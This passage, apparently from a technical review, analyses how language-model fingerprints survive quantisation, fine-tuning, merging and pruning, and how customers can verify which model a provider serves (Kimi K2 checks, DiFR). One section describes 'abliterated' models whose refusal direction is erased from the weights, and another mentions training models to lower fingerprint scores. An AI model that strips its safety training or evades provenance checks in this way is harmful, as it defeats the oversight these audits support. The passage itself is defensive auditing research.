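These results are compatible with the original REEF experiments, in which unrelated models averaged only 0.24, because Zhang and colleagues compared every suspect with one source model, Llama-2-7B. CKA is the cosine between two tables, so a score of 0.24 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. Two suspects could both be 76 degrees from Llama-2-7B and still have identical tables. We can therefore infer very little from low scores against one model about how other unrelated models would score against each other.

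Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, found the same contrast. Llama-2-7B's chat version had a CKA of 0.37 with Amber and 0.42 with OpenLLaMA-7B, which have the same architecture but which other developers trained from scratch. Other unrelated pairs scored far higher, with 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM4-9B and 0.91 for ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral-7B scored only 0.32 with Solar-10.7B, whose developer built it from Mistral-7B's weights by adding layers and training it further.

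REEF scores also depend on the prompts. *SELF* (2025) reports scores between Llama-2-7B and seven unrelated models on five sets of prompts. The scores varied widely and reached 0.68 on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Zhang and colleagues had seen a smaller effect. The gap between the scores of derivatives and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA and about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. They recommended TruthfulQA because it gave the widest gap, but they had measured that gap only for Llama-2-7B. Tang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, and with their models the scores of the two groups overlapped.

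### Comparing updates instead of hidden states

TrFP is based on the idea that two models can reach similar hidden states through different steps. Tang and colleagues use the term "computational trajectory" for the sequence of changes that a model's layers make to a hidden state. A derivative should inherit most of its source model's trajectory, while separately trained models may distribute computation across their layers differently.

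Let $h^{(l)}$ be the last token's hidden state after $l$ layers, so that $h^{(0)}$ is its embedding. The next layer's update is $d^{(l)} = h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}$. TrFP records three numbers for each prompt and layer:

$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\|d^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|}, \qquad \delta^{(l)} = \rho^{(l)} - \rho^{(l-1)}, \qquad e^{(l)} = \|h^{(l+1)} - h^{(0)}\|.$$

The number $\rho$ is the size of the update relative to the hidden state the layer received, and $\delta$ is the change in $\rho$ from the previous layer, set to 0 for the first layer. The number $e$ is the hidden state's distance from its starting point.

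For example, suppose a two-layer model turns the hidden state (3, 4) into (6, 8) and then into (0, 8). The first layer adds an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, to a hidden state of length 5. The second layer adds an update of (−6, 0), which has length 6, to a hidden state of length 10.

| Layer | Update | $\rho$ | $\delta$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 4) | 1.0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | (−6, 0) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 5 |

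The updates have lengths 5 and 6, but the hidden state ends up only 5 from where it began, because they partly cancel.

TrFP doesn't need models to share coordinates. Swapping the two entries in every hidden state gives (4, 3), (8, 6) and (8, 0), but every length and every number in the last three columns stays the same. A rotation $Q$ doesn't change them either, because each update $d$ becomes $dQ$ and $\|dQ\| = \|d\|$. Models with different hidden sizes can also be compared, since each is represented by just three numbers per prompt and layer.

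Any two models share some features, such as larger updates in certain layers. To remove them, the verifier subtracts each layer's average over the prompts, then divides each of the three quantities by its overall spread so that none dominates. The resulting numbers describe how each prompt differs from the average prompt. The verifier matches the two models' layers by relative depth, computes the cosine between their three numbers for each prompt and layer, and averages the cosines. With 200 prompts, Llama-2-7B's fingerprint has 32 × 200 × 3 = 19,200 numbers and takes up about 77 kilobytes.

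$\delta$ is the difference between two values of $\rho$, so it adds no information and only changes the weighting. Tang and colleagues tested every combination of $\rho$, $\delta$ and $e$, and found that $\rho$ and $e$ alone separated related from unrelated models as well as all three did. They kept $\delta$ because it raised the scores of modified models.

### The test on 14 source models

For their main comparison, Tang and colleagues collected eight models from each of the same seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. They used each family's base and instruct models as sources and compared these 14 with all 56 models. Excluding self-comparisons left 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. They classified a pair as related if it scored at least 0.5, a threshold taken from earlier work. PCS can't process the seven quantised models, so it was tested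 on only 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.

| Method | Unrelated pairs rejected | Related pairs found | Average, unrelated pairs | Average, related pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0% | 100% | 0.728 | 0.889 |
| CREF | 2.1% | 100% | 0.692 | 0.898 |
| AttnDiff | 28.6% | 100% | 0.751 | 0.988 |
| PCS | 100% | 91.7% | 0.034 | 0.906 |
| ICS | 100% | 93.9% | 0.003 | 0.933 |
| TrFP | 100% | 100% | 0.248 | 0.887 |

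REEF accepted all 770 pairs, so finding every related pair doesn't show that it can distinguish related models from unrelated ones. PCS and ICS raised no false alarms but missed seven and six related pairs, respectively. A match from either is therefore stronger evidence of copying than a match from REEF at this threshold.

TrFP was the only method without errors, but it reduces the effect of convergence without eliminating it. Its average of 0.248 for unrelated pairs is well above chance. The cosine of two random vectors with three entries has a standard deviation of 0.577, so an average over 200 independent prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.04, even at a single layer. The trajectories of unrelated models must therefore have something in common too, perhaps because some prompts cause unusually large updates in almost any model.

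### What a better threshold could do

Using the same threshold of 0.5 for every method is unfair to methods that typically produce high scores. AttnDiff's related pairs averaged 0.988 and its unrelated pairs 0.751, so a threshold of 0.9 might have separated most of them. Tang and colleagues don't report results for other thresholds, or any measure that doesn't require one.

*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested REEF without a fixed threshold, using it to rank up to 19 possible parents for each of 22 models whose parents are publicly documented. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. In about 97 percent of comparisons, a true parent scored higher than a model from a different family. REEF's scores are therefore much more informative than a rejection rate of 0 percent suggests, provided the verifier compares them with each other.

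A verifier could therefore calibrate REEF against unrelated models, as Sionic AI did with Phi in the Solar Open dispute. But calibration can't correct a wrong ranking, so Qwen3-1.7B's base model would still score higher with Qwen2.5-7B than with its own instruct version. Ranking alone also fails if the true parent isn't among the candidates.

### The conflict over AttnDiff

The two teams' results differ most for AttnDiff. In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 0.165 for eight unrelated models, while Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.751.

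A faulty reimplementation is one possible explanation. The two teams' AttnDiff scores differ by less than 0.003 on six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but this is only weak evidence against a fault, because nearly identical models would score close to 1 under almost any version of the method.

The prompts may also have differed, because Tang and colleagues built their own 60 pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that the average for unrelated models rose to 0.342 when they shortened the prompts from about 30 words to 10, and to 0.271 when they kept one singular value instead of three. Neither change brings the average halfway to 0.751.

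The choice of source model could matter more. Zhang and colleagues compared all eight unrelated models with Llama-2-7B, which was not among the 56 models in the later test, so the two averages have no pair in common. The later results also weakly suggest that AttnDiff's scores depend heavily on the family. AttnDiff rejected 28.6 percent of the 672 unrelated pairs, or 192 pairs, which is exactly the number that involve any given family. (Its two source models were each compared with 48 unrelated models, and the other 12 source models were each compared with its eight models.) AttnDiff may therefore have rejected every unrelated pair involving one unusual family and no others. If Llama-2-7B is similarly unusual, both averages could be correct.

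However, other scores in the original paper suggest that Llama-2-7B isn't unusual. They involve FuseLLM-7B, a model whose makers combined the output probabilities of Llama-2-7B, MPT-7B and a third model. Its weights are almost identical to Llama-2-7B's, with a PCS of 0.9997. Zhang and colleagues report these AttnDiff scores:

| Pair | AttnDiff score | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| FuseLLM-7B and Llama-2-7B | 0.996 | 5° |
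| FuseLLM-7B and MPT-7B | 0.785 | 38° |
| Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B | 0.219 | 77° |

The angle between two directions can't be larger than the sum of their angles to a third. If FuseLLM-7B is 5 degrees from Llama-2-7B and 38 degrees from MPT-7B, then Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B are at most 43 degrees apart, and their score must be at least 0.73. The three scores can't all come from the same prompts and procedure. If the two FuseLLM-7B scores are right, Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B score about as high as the unrelated pairs in the later test.

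The original REEF paper also contains evidence that independently trained models can score as relatives. FuseLLM-7B scored 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B and 0.62 with MPT-7B, which implies that Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B would score at least 0.60 with each other. The paper counts the 0.62 as a success because MPT-7B is one of FuseLLM-7B's sources. But FuseLLM-7B could have got that score without any contribution from MPT-7B, just by staying close to Llama-2-7B.

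AttnDiff's threshold results also conflict with the paper's listed scores. At a threshold of 0.9, the reported precision and F1 score imply that the method missed 8 of 36 derivatives of Llama-2-7B, yet every listed score for models in this group is above 0.98. Given these inconsistencies, the original figures are not strong evidence against the later ones. AttnDiff's code is public, so another team could resolve the disagreement by running it with the original prompts on the seven newer families.

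### How far the results can be trusted

Tang and Wu, two of the four researchers behind TrFP, had also helped create CREF. Their finding that CREF rejected only 14 of 672 unrelated pairs is more credible because it reflects badly on their own earlier method. Wu also helped rank parents with REEF, so that test isn't independent of this one. Two separate teams, Liu and colleagues and the *SELF* researchers, found high REEF scores for unrelated models, although both were also promoting their own methods.

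TrFP's perfect result has less support. Its designers tested it themselves, and they compared combinations of the three quantities on the same models they used for the final result. The 672 unrelated pairs are far from independent, because they come from only 21 pairs of families. Zero errors in 21 independent cases would rule out only error rates above about 13 percent, with 95 percent confidence. In TrFP's favour, three of the 21 family pairs match one Qwen family with another, and it rejected all of those too.

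## What fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and pruning do to the score

To be useful, a fingerprint must match models derived from the original as well as rule out unrelated ones. Whether an activation direction still matches after a modification depends on how the modification changes the difference between the model's activations on the two groups of prompts, since any shift common to both groups cancels.

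Write the source model's difference in means as $r$ and the derivative's as $r + e$. If the change $e$ is perpendicular to $r$ and $s$ times as long, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

In the toy model, the original difference $r$ is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. Adding the perpendicular change (1, −1, 0), which has length 1.41, gives (3, 1, 1). The change is almost half as long as $r$ ($s$ = 0.47), but the cosine score is still 0.905.

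Xu and Sheng measured the refusal direction in derivatives of seven base models. The last column below is the value of $s$ that would produce the average score. This value is only a rough guide, because their fingerprint averages directions over many layers.

| Modification | Lowest cosine | Average | Highest | Implied sideways change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.966 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 18% |
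| Adapters | 0.795 | 0.904 | 0.961 | 47% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.681 | 0.845 | 0.934 | 63% |
| Merging | 0.669 | 0.724 | 0.785 | 95% |

Every score is at least 30 standard deviations above the chance level for unrelated models, so the method recognised all these derivatives. But Xu and Sheng summarise the results too favourably. They write that similarity stays above 0.9 after common modifications such as fine-tuning and quantisation, yet only three of the seven fine-tuning scores are that high. They also write that standard derivatives exceed 0.80, but 10 of the 28 scores are lower, including all seven for merging. A threshold of 0.80 would reject those 10 genuine derivatives, while the suggested threshold of 0.2 accepts all 28.

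Some models also differ from the average pattern. Mixtral's adapter score (0.795) is lower than its fine-tuning score (0.934), and for both Llama models fine-tuning lowered the cosine more than merging did. The type of modification is therefore a poor predictor of any one model's score.

### Quantisation

Rounding moves the direction only slightly because the errors are small and unrelated to the direction. Suppose a matrix's weights follow a normal distribution, and the 16 values of a 4-bit format are evenly spaced from three standard deviations below the mean to three above. Neighbouring values are then 0.4 standard deviations apart, and the typical rounding error is 0.4/√12, or about 0.12 standard deviations.

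If the original matrix is $W$ and the rounding errors are $E$, the quantised layer multiplies the difference in means by $W + E$. The resulting error is about 12 percent as long as the correct result and nearly perpendicular to it, so the cosine for that step is about 0.993. Other layers add their own errors. The only quantised copy that Xu and Sheng identify, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, has a cosine of 0.982, which implies a perpendicular error of 19 percent. Adding more prompts wouldn't remove the error, because the rounded weights are the same for every prompt.

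This calculation doesn't apply to quantisers that rotate the hidden states, such as QuaRot.

Tang and colleagues tested other fingerprints on copies of Falcon3-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-1.7B quantised with GPTQ, which rounds a model's weights layer by layer. AttnDiff scored 0.98 to 0.99, TrFP 0.83 to 0.92, CREF 0.74 to 0.91 and REEF 0.73 to 0.85. The last three ranges are surprisingly low, since rounding should barely change how the prompts relate to one another. Comparing a base model with a quantised copy of its instruct version could produce such scores. In the same researchers' REEF test, base and instruct versions averaged 0.84 before the bias correction.

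ICS scored at least 0.98 for two of the copies but only 0.007 for OLMo-2-7B, which is what unrelated models get. The low score is more likely due to an error in reading the compressed weights, since rounding errors of 12 percent can't explain it.

### Adapters and fine-tuning

An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$, which becomes $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ might have 16 columns and $A$ 16 rows. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the adapter can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. The change can still be large, so an adapter can move the refusal direction a long way.

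Full fine-tuning can change every weight, although a short run usually changes each one very little. UltraMedical, a medical model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 0.730. Xu and Sheng don't report how long the fine-tuned models they tested were trained, so we can't tell whether the cause was the amount of training or its subject.

Tang and colleagues report how much further training six derivatives of Llama-2-7B received. The most was 700 billion tokens, about a third of the amount used to train Llama-2-7B originally.

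| Derivative | Further training (tokens) | PCS | ICS | REEF | CREF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.463 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
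| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.016 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.983 | 1.000 |

ICS falls faster than PCS because it multiplies weight matrices together. If each of four factors has a cosine $c$ with its original, and the changes are unrelated, their product has a cosine of about $c^4$ with the original product. For CodeLlama, $c = 0.533$ would give a cosine of about 0.08. The actual score is lower, so the embeddings and late layers that ICS uses probably changed more than the average weight.

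Zhang and colleagues, who introduced REEF, had tested the same six derivatives and found much lower PCS scores: 0.025 for WizardMath and about 0.01 for the three models with more training. Changes to the weights can't explain WizardMath's score, because its ICS in the same test was 0.9994. The weights probably no longer lined up. Adding a token to the vocabulary adds a row to the embedding matrix. If that matrix comes first in the PCS vector, one extra row shifts every later weight by 4,096 places, and the cosine falls to about zero. Zhang and colleagues mention that Chinese-Llama-2 has an expanded vocabulary. Tang and colleagues aligned the corresponding weights before comparing them, which would avoid the problem.

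REEF, CREF, AttnDiff and TrFP scores barely change even after the longest training. TrFP scored 0.9996 after 5 million further tokens and 0.9995 after 700 billion. A score this stable is good evidence of descent, but a verifier could not use it to tell whether someone had retrained the model.

Scores so close to 1 may also be peculiar to Llama-2-7B. In the test on seven newer families, related pairs averaged 0.89 for both REEF and TrFP. One possible explanation is that a few prompts produce extremely large hidden states in Llama-2-7B. Those prompts would dominate both the CKA tables and the averages that TrFP subtracts, so any derivative that still produced those large states would score near 1, whatever else had changed. A verifier could test this by removing the most extreme prompts and recomputing the scores.

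Liu and colleagues tested long fine-tuning with their own fingerprint, FNF. They find groups of hidden-state entries that rise and fall together as the model processes a text, and average each group's activity at every token. They then correlate these averages between groups in two models. With 64 groups per model, there are 4,096 possible pairs, and the score is the correlation of the best-matching pair, averaged over ten texts.

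FNF gave Vicuna a score of 0.60 against the chat version of Llama-2-7B, Chinese-Llama-2 0.96, CodeLlama 0.92 and Llemma 0.83. Vicuna scored lowest of the four, although it had the least further training. All four scored higher than the unrelated Amber (0.30) and OpenLLaMA-7B (0.21). However, models from two different generations of Qwen scored 0.58 against each other, so a score near 0.6 doesn't show that one model contains the other's weights.

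### Merging

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights entry by entry. If the changes are small, this roughly averages their hidden states too. Suppose two fine-tuned models each have a cosine of 0.845 with their common source, and their changes are perpendicular to each other and to the source's direction. Each change is 0.63 times as long as the original difference. Averaging halves each change, so their combined length is 0.45 times that of the original difference, and the merged model has a cosine of 0.91 with the source. A merge of two ordinary derivatives should therefore be closer to the source than either of them.

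Xu and Sheng found the opposite, with merged models scoring only 0.67 to 0.79. The models used in the merges may have had much more training than the fine-tuned models in the same table, and some may even have come from outside the source's family. Averaging the source's direction with an unrelated one of equal length would give a cosine of 0.71, close to the reported average. The only merge Xu and Sheng identify is MistLlama, a Llama model, and they don't list which models were combined to make it.

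Tang and colleagues chose a merge with known parents. EvoLLM-JP-7B combines the weights of three models: Shisa-gamma-7B, WizardMath-7B-1.1 and Abel-7B-002.

| Method | Scores with the three parents |
|---|---|
| PCS | 0.999 |
| ICS | 0.93–0.95 |
| REEF | 0.89–0.93 |
| CREF | 0.95–0.97 |
| AttnDiff | 0.99–1.00 |
| TrFP | 0.80–0.81 |

The PCS scores put the merged model's weights within 3 degrees of each parent's, so any two parents are within 6 degrees of each other. Separate training could not produce weights that close, so the parents must share an earlier source. PCS shows that the merged model belongs to this group, but not how much each parent contributed.

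TrFP's scores are lowest here even though the weights barely differ. Llemma's weights are 59 degrees from Llama-2-7B's, but that pair's TrFP score is 0.9995. A TrFP score therefore doesn't measure how much a model's weights have changed, and comparing scores from different families doesn't show which model's weights changed more.

Liu and colleagues tested the same merge and found FNF scores of 0.84 to 0.96. They also list CKA scores of 0.9635, 0.9526 and 0.9374, which are identical to the REEF scores that Zhang and colleagues had published. Liu and colleagues probably reused those figures, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

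### Pruning

The effect of pruning depends on which weights it removes. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the smaller half contributes only 7 percent of the sum of squares. Deleting that half would leave a cosine similarity of √0.93, or 0.96, with the original weights, whereas deleting a random half would leave 0.71. Zhang and colleagues report PCS scores of 0.956 to 0.962 for three versions of Llama-2-7B with unstructured pruning, which is consistent with deleting about the smallest half of the weights.

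The refusal direction changed much more in the one pruned model that Xu and Sheng tested. They compared this Llama model only with five other derivatives of Llama 3.1, not with the source itself, and the cosines were 0.29 to 0.34. One of the five was the quantised copy, whose direction is 11 degrees from the source's and 73 degrees from the pruned model's. The pruned model's direction must therefore be between 62 and 84 degrees from the source's, so their cosine is between about 0.11 and 0.47.

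A verifier using SimHash would probably have missed the relationship. The pruned model's five hash scores were between 0.08 and 0.16, all below the threshold of 0.2, and unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.125.

However, pruning may not be the main cause of the low cosines. According to Neural Magic's description of its model, *Sparse-Llama-3.1-8B-2of4* (2024), the company kept two of every four weights in the layers' matrices, then trained the pruned model on 13 billion tokens to recover the lost accuracy. Neural Magic had started from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B (*Sparse-Llama-3.1-8B-gsm8k-2of4*, 2024), but Xu and Sheng list the instruct version as the source model. The scores therefore combine the effects of pruning, further training and a different starting point.

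A rough calculation suggests that pruning contributed little. Deleting the smaller half of a matrix's weights changes its output by about 27 percent (√0.07), or 2.3 times as much as rounding to 4 bits. If the sideways change grows in proportion, it would be about 44 percent of the original difference's length, leaving a cosine of about 0.92. A cosine of 0.3 requires a sideways change more than three times that length. The low cosine is more likely due to the starting point, because the pruned model was made from the pretrained model, which had not had the instruct version's safety training. Comparing the pruned model with the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B would test this.

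The pruned model still works despite its low fingerprint scores. Neural Magic reports that it averages 62.16 on a standard set of benchmarks, compared with 63.19 before pruning.

Structured pruning removes whole parts of the network, such as layers, attention heads or entries of the hidden state. The Sheared-Llama models, pruned from Llama-2-7B, have smaller hidden sizes, so a verifier can't compare their refusal directions with the original's without knowing which entries remain. Tang and colleagues tested the other methods on three versions of each model size: just after pruning, after further pretraining, and after fine-tuning on ShareGPT chats.

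| Method | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ICS | 0.29–0.45 | 0.40–0.57 |
| REEF | 0.42–0.67 | 0.63–1.00 |
| CREF | 0.69–0.94 | 0.74–1.00 |
| AttnDiff | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TrFP | 0.88–0.89 | 0.91–1.00 |

AttnDiff and TrFP were the most stable. REEF gave one derivative a score of only 0.42, about what the unrelated OpenLLaMA-7B scored in Liu and colleagues' test.

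Zhang and colleagues report much higher REEF scores for the same six models, between 0.93 and 1.00, but their results probably contain a copying error. The scores for the three larger models (0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991) appear again in the same order for three parents of FuseChat, a merged model. Tang and colleagues found 0.9992 for the last of the pruned models, so the FuseChat figures are more likely to be wrong.

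That last score, 0.9992, is strange. In Tang and colleagues' test, the larger pruned model had a REEF score of only 0.67 with Llama-2-7B before the chat fine-tuning. There is no obvious reason why training on chats would raise it so much, and the PCS and ICS scores show no sign that the weights moved back towards Llama-2-7B's. If a few extreme prompts dominate the comparison, fine-tuning may simply have made the model's activations on those prompts more like Llama-2-7B's.

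Other tests also show that REEF's result depends on the pruning technique. Zhang and colleagues found that it still recognised versions of Llama-2-7B that had lost 90 percent of their parameters or 27 layers, though some of these models had become very bad at predicting text. Liu and colleagues removed half the parameters of Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna with each of four techniques. Most CKA scores were above 0.8, but Wanda-sp, which removes whole neurons, lowered them to 0.28 for the chat model and 0.001 for Vicuna. FNF scored at least 0.50 in all eight cases.

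### A distilled model that began as Llama

Xu and Sheng also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which they classify as a distillation. Its cosines with the quantised, adapted, fine-tuned and merged Llama models were 0.53 to 0.63. They say these scores are low because distillation transfers knowledge without preserving the original parameters.

This model did inherit Llama's parameters, as an ordinary fine-tuned derivative does. Its developer, DeepSeek, lists Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and says it fine-tuned the R1-Distill models on text generated by its larger model, R1. According to the licence note, DeepSeek started from the pretrained version and used 800,000 samples for the series. Like the pruned model, this one started from a different version than the source on Xu and Sheng's list, which may have lowered its scores.

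A new model trained from random weights on another model's answers would get its own arbitrary coordinates, so its refusal direction should have a cosine of about zero with the teacher's. The scores of 0.53 to 0.63 therefore show that a fingerprint can survive fine-tuning on another model's text, not that it can survive distillation. They also provide no information about R1, because the model was trained on R1's answers but doesn't contain its weights.

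### Models with refusals removed

Removing a model's refusals might seem to put the fingerprint most at risk. Xu and Sheng tested two models for this, one of which has "abliterated" in its name, an informal term for permanently changing the weights to erase a refusal direction. In the toy model, erasing the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) from every hidden state would reduce the difference in means from (2, 2, 1) to (0, 0, 0), leaving no direction to compare.

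A real fingerprint can survive because it averages directions from many layers, which don't all match the erased one. Suppose the erased direction has a cosine $c$ with the source model's fingerprint. Removing it from the fingerprint leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

This ignores any changes the erasure causes in later layers. The abliterated model scored 0.47, which would correspond to $c = 0.88$. The other model, whose makers describe it only as jailbroken, scored 0.50.

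Xu and Sheng treat the fall to about 0.5 as a sign of tampering with a model's safety training. But both models' names identify them as versions of Llama 3, while the only Llama models of that size on the list of sources are Llama 3.1. If Xu and Sheng compared them with Llama 3.1, the scores reflect both the removal of refusals and the differences between the two releases. To separate these effects, they would need to score an unmodified Llama 3 model against the same source. If it also scored about 0.5, the fall would not be evidence of tampering.

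Even without that problem, a score of 0.5 would be weak evidence of tampering. The R1-Distill model scored almost as low after fine-tuning on another model's answers, and the pruned model scored even lower, though neither developer was trying to remove refusals. The scores are still far enough from zero to show that the models share weights with the source, but a verifier would need other evidence to find out what had changed.

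Tang and colleagues ran the only reported adaptive test of TrFP, training models to lower their scores. Keeping the probe set private preserved the match in that test.

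## Checking the exact model a provider is serving

A robust fingerprint can't confirm that a provider is running the exact model a customer paid for, because it can stay nearly the same after the model is modified. A 4-bit copy can have a refusal-direction cosine of 0.98 with its source, and a derivative of Llama-2-7B still had a TrFP score close to 1 after 700 billion tokens of further training.

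A stricter threshold, such as 0.99, might catch the 4-bit copy if honest runs of the original always scored above it, but Xu and Sheng did not measure how much the cosine varies between honest runs. Even a cosine of exactly 1 would show only that the difference between the model's activations on two groups of prompts had stayed the same. A provider could change what the model says about medicine or the provider's own products without affecting that difference.

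### Kimi K2 at different providers

Customers have good reason to check which model a provider is serving. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many providers sell access to the models. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API. The requests test tool calls, in which the model writes a structured instruction for other software to do something, such as run a search.

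Trigger similarity measures how well the provider's model agrees with the official one about when to call a tool. If both call a tool on $TP$ requests, only the provider's model does on $FP$, and only the official one does on $FN$, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Format accuracy is the share of the provider's tool calls that follow the required format. These are some of the results for the 0905 version of Kimi K2 on 15 November 2025:

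| Provider or software | Trigger similarity | Format accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 100% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang | at least 80% | 73.1% |

Even the official API's results vary from run to run, because the model samples its words partly at random. The similarity between runs averaged 84 percent and never fell below 82.7 percent, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80 percent. Groq and Nebius failed, and Nebius's model called a tool only 644 times, compared with 1,274 for the official one.

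A low score doesn't show that a provider swapped or compressed the model. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models, had format accuracy about as low as Together's, though Moonshot presumably tested them with the published weights. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a first attempt to run the published weights also produced broken tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (April 2026) attributes many strange benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, though it also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own API and other providers'.

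### Telling a change from numerical noise

Quality tests like Moonshot's can't distinguish a changed model from a badly configured one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) propose in *DiFR* that a verifier recompute the provider's work. The provider promises to follow a specification that covers the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. The verifier then decides whether numerical noise explains every difference between the two sets of results or the provider departed from the specification.

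Noise arises because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. The 16-bit format bf16, for example, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. In a language model, the order depends on the type and number of chips, the software, and how many other customers' requests the server is processing. Some models also send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and other customers' requests can affect which ones it goes through.

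These tiny differences can change the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the token it rated most likely, and produced 80 different answers. Engineers can remove this variation by keeping the hardware and software the same and using routines that always add numbers in the same order. A verifier could then require an exact match, but providers use many different set-ups.

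The verifier therefore has to measure the noise. It runs the specification on trusted machines, in every setup it would accept, and records how far each run diverges from its reference. It then chooses a threshold that few honest runs exceed. If 1 percent of honest batches exceed it, the false positive rate is 1 percent. Accepting a wider range of setups raises the threshold and makes small changes to the model harder to detect.

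### Activation-DiFR step by step

Karvonen and colleagues describe two ways to measure the divergence. One of them, Activation-DiFR, compares hidden states on the text that the customer actually received:

1. The provider generates an answer and records the hidden state $a$, a list of $D$ numbers, at some or all of its tokens.
2. The provider uses a seed shared with the verifier to create a random matrix $P$ with $k$ rows, where $k$ is much smaller than $D$. The rows are perpendicular to each other. The provider computes $f = Pa$ and sends these $k$ numbers with the answer.
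3. The verifier runs the released model on the prompt and the answer together, obtains its own hidden state $\hat a$ at the same token, and computes $\hat f = P\hat a$.
4. The verifier computes the distance $d = \|f - \hat f\|$, averages it over the tokens, and compares the average with the threshold.

Because multiplication by $P$ is linear, $f - \hat f = P(a - \hat a)$, so the distance depends only on how the two hidden states differ. Suppose the provider's hidden state is (2.1, 1.9, 1.0) and the verifier's is (2, 2, 1). If $P$ has the single row (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), then $f$ is 2.70 and $\hat f$ is 2.67, so the distance is 0.03. With the row (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), both would be 3 and the difference would go undetected. Using more rows makes this less likely. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, enough random rows approximately preserve distances.

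SimHash also uses random vectors but keeps only the sign of each product. Activation-DiFR keeps the products themselves, so it can detect changes far too small to flip a sign.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it. A model must generate tokens one at a time, but a verifier who already has the text can process all its tokens in parallel, which typically gives three to five times the throughput. Providers' errors are also systematic and affect many answers, so the verifier needs to check only a random sample.

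### How well it detects quantisation

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The reference runs used bf16 and vLLM on H200 chips, and the other honest runs changed the chip, the number of chips or the software. The faulty runs included one with 4-bit weights and one with an 8-bit cache, which stores the model's record of earlier tokens at lower precision. Another used the wrong random seed, and another used a slightly higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

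The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a faulty batch diverges more than an honest one. The "strict" columns measure performance only at false positive rates below 1 percent, on a scale where 0.5 still means random guessing.

| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, strict |
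|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999, the result in the paper's abstract. The strict figure matters more to anyone who might accuse a provider. If the researchers used the usual formula for this scale, the two-token figure of 0.985 means catching about 97 percent of the quantised batches, and the one-token figure of 0.666 means catching about a third.

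The strict columns are also preferable because hardware differences hardly affect them. Using the wrong seed changes which tokens the provider picks, but the verifier computes its hidden states from those same tokens, so the check should not detect it. Yet the wrong-seed runs have an AUC of 0.85 from a single token. This is probably due to hardware, because the honest batches come from several set-ups and each faulty run from only one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their classifiers can detect such differences. The strict score for the wrong seed is 0.51, which is close to chance.

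None of the faulty runs used a fine-tuned model, so the results don't show whether a check on ordinary prompts would detect light fine-tuning. Four-bit rounding changes nearly every weight, whereas light fine-tuning may change the hidden states noticeably only on certain topics.

### TOPLOC

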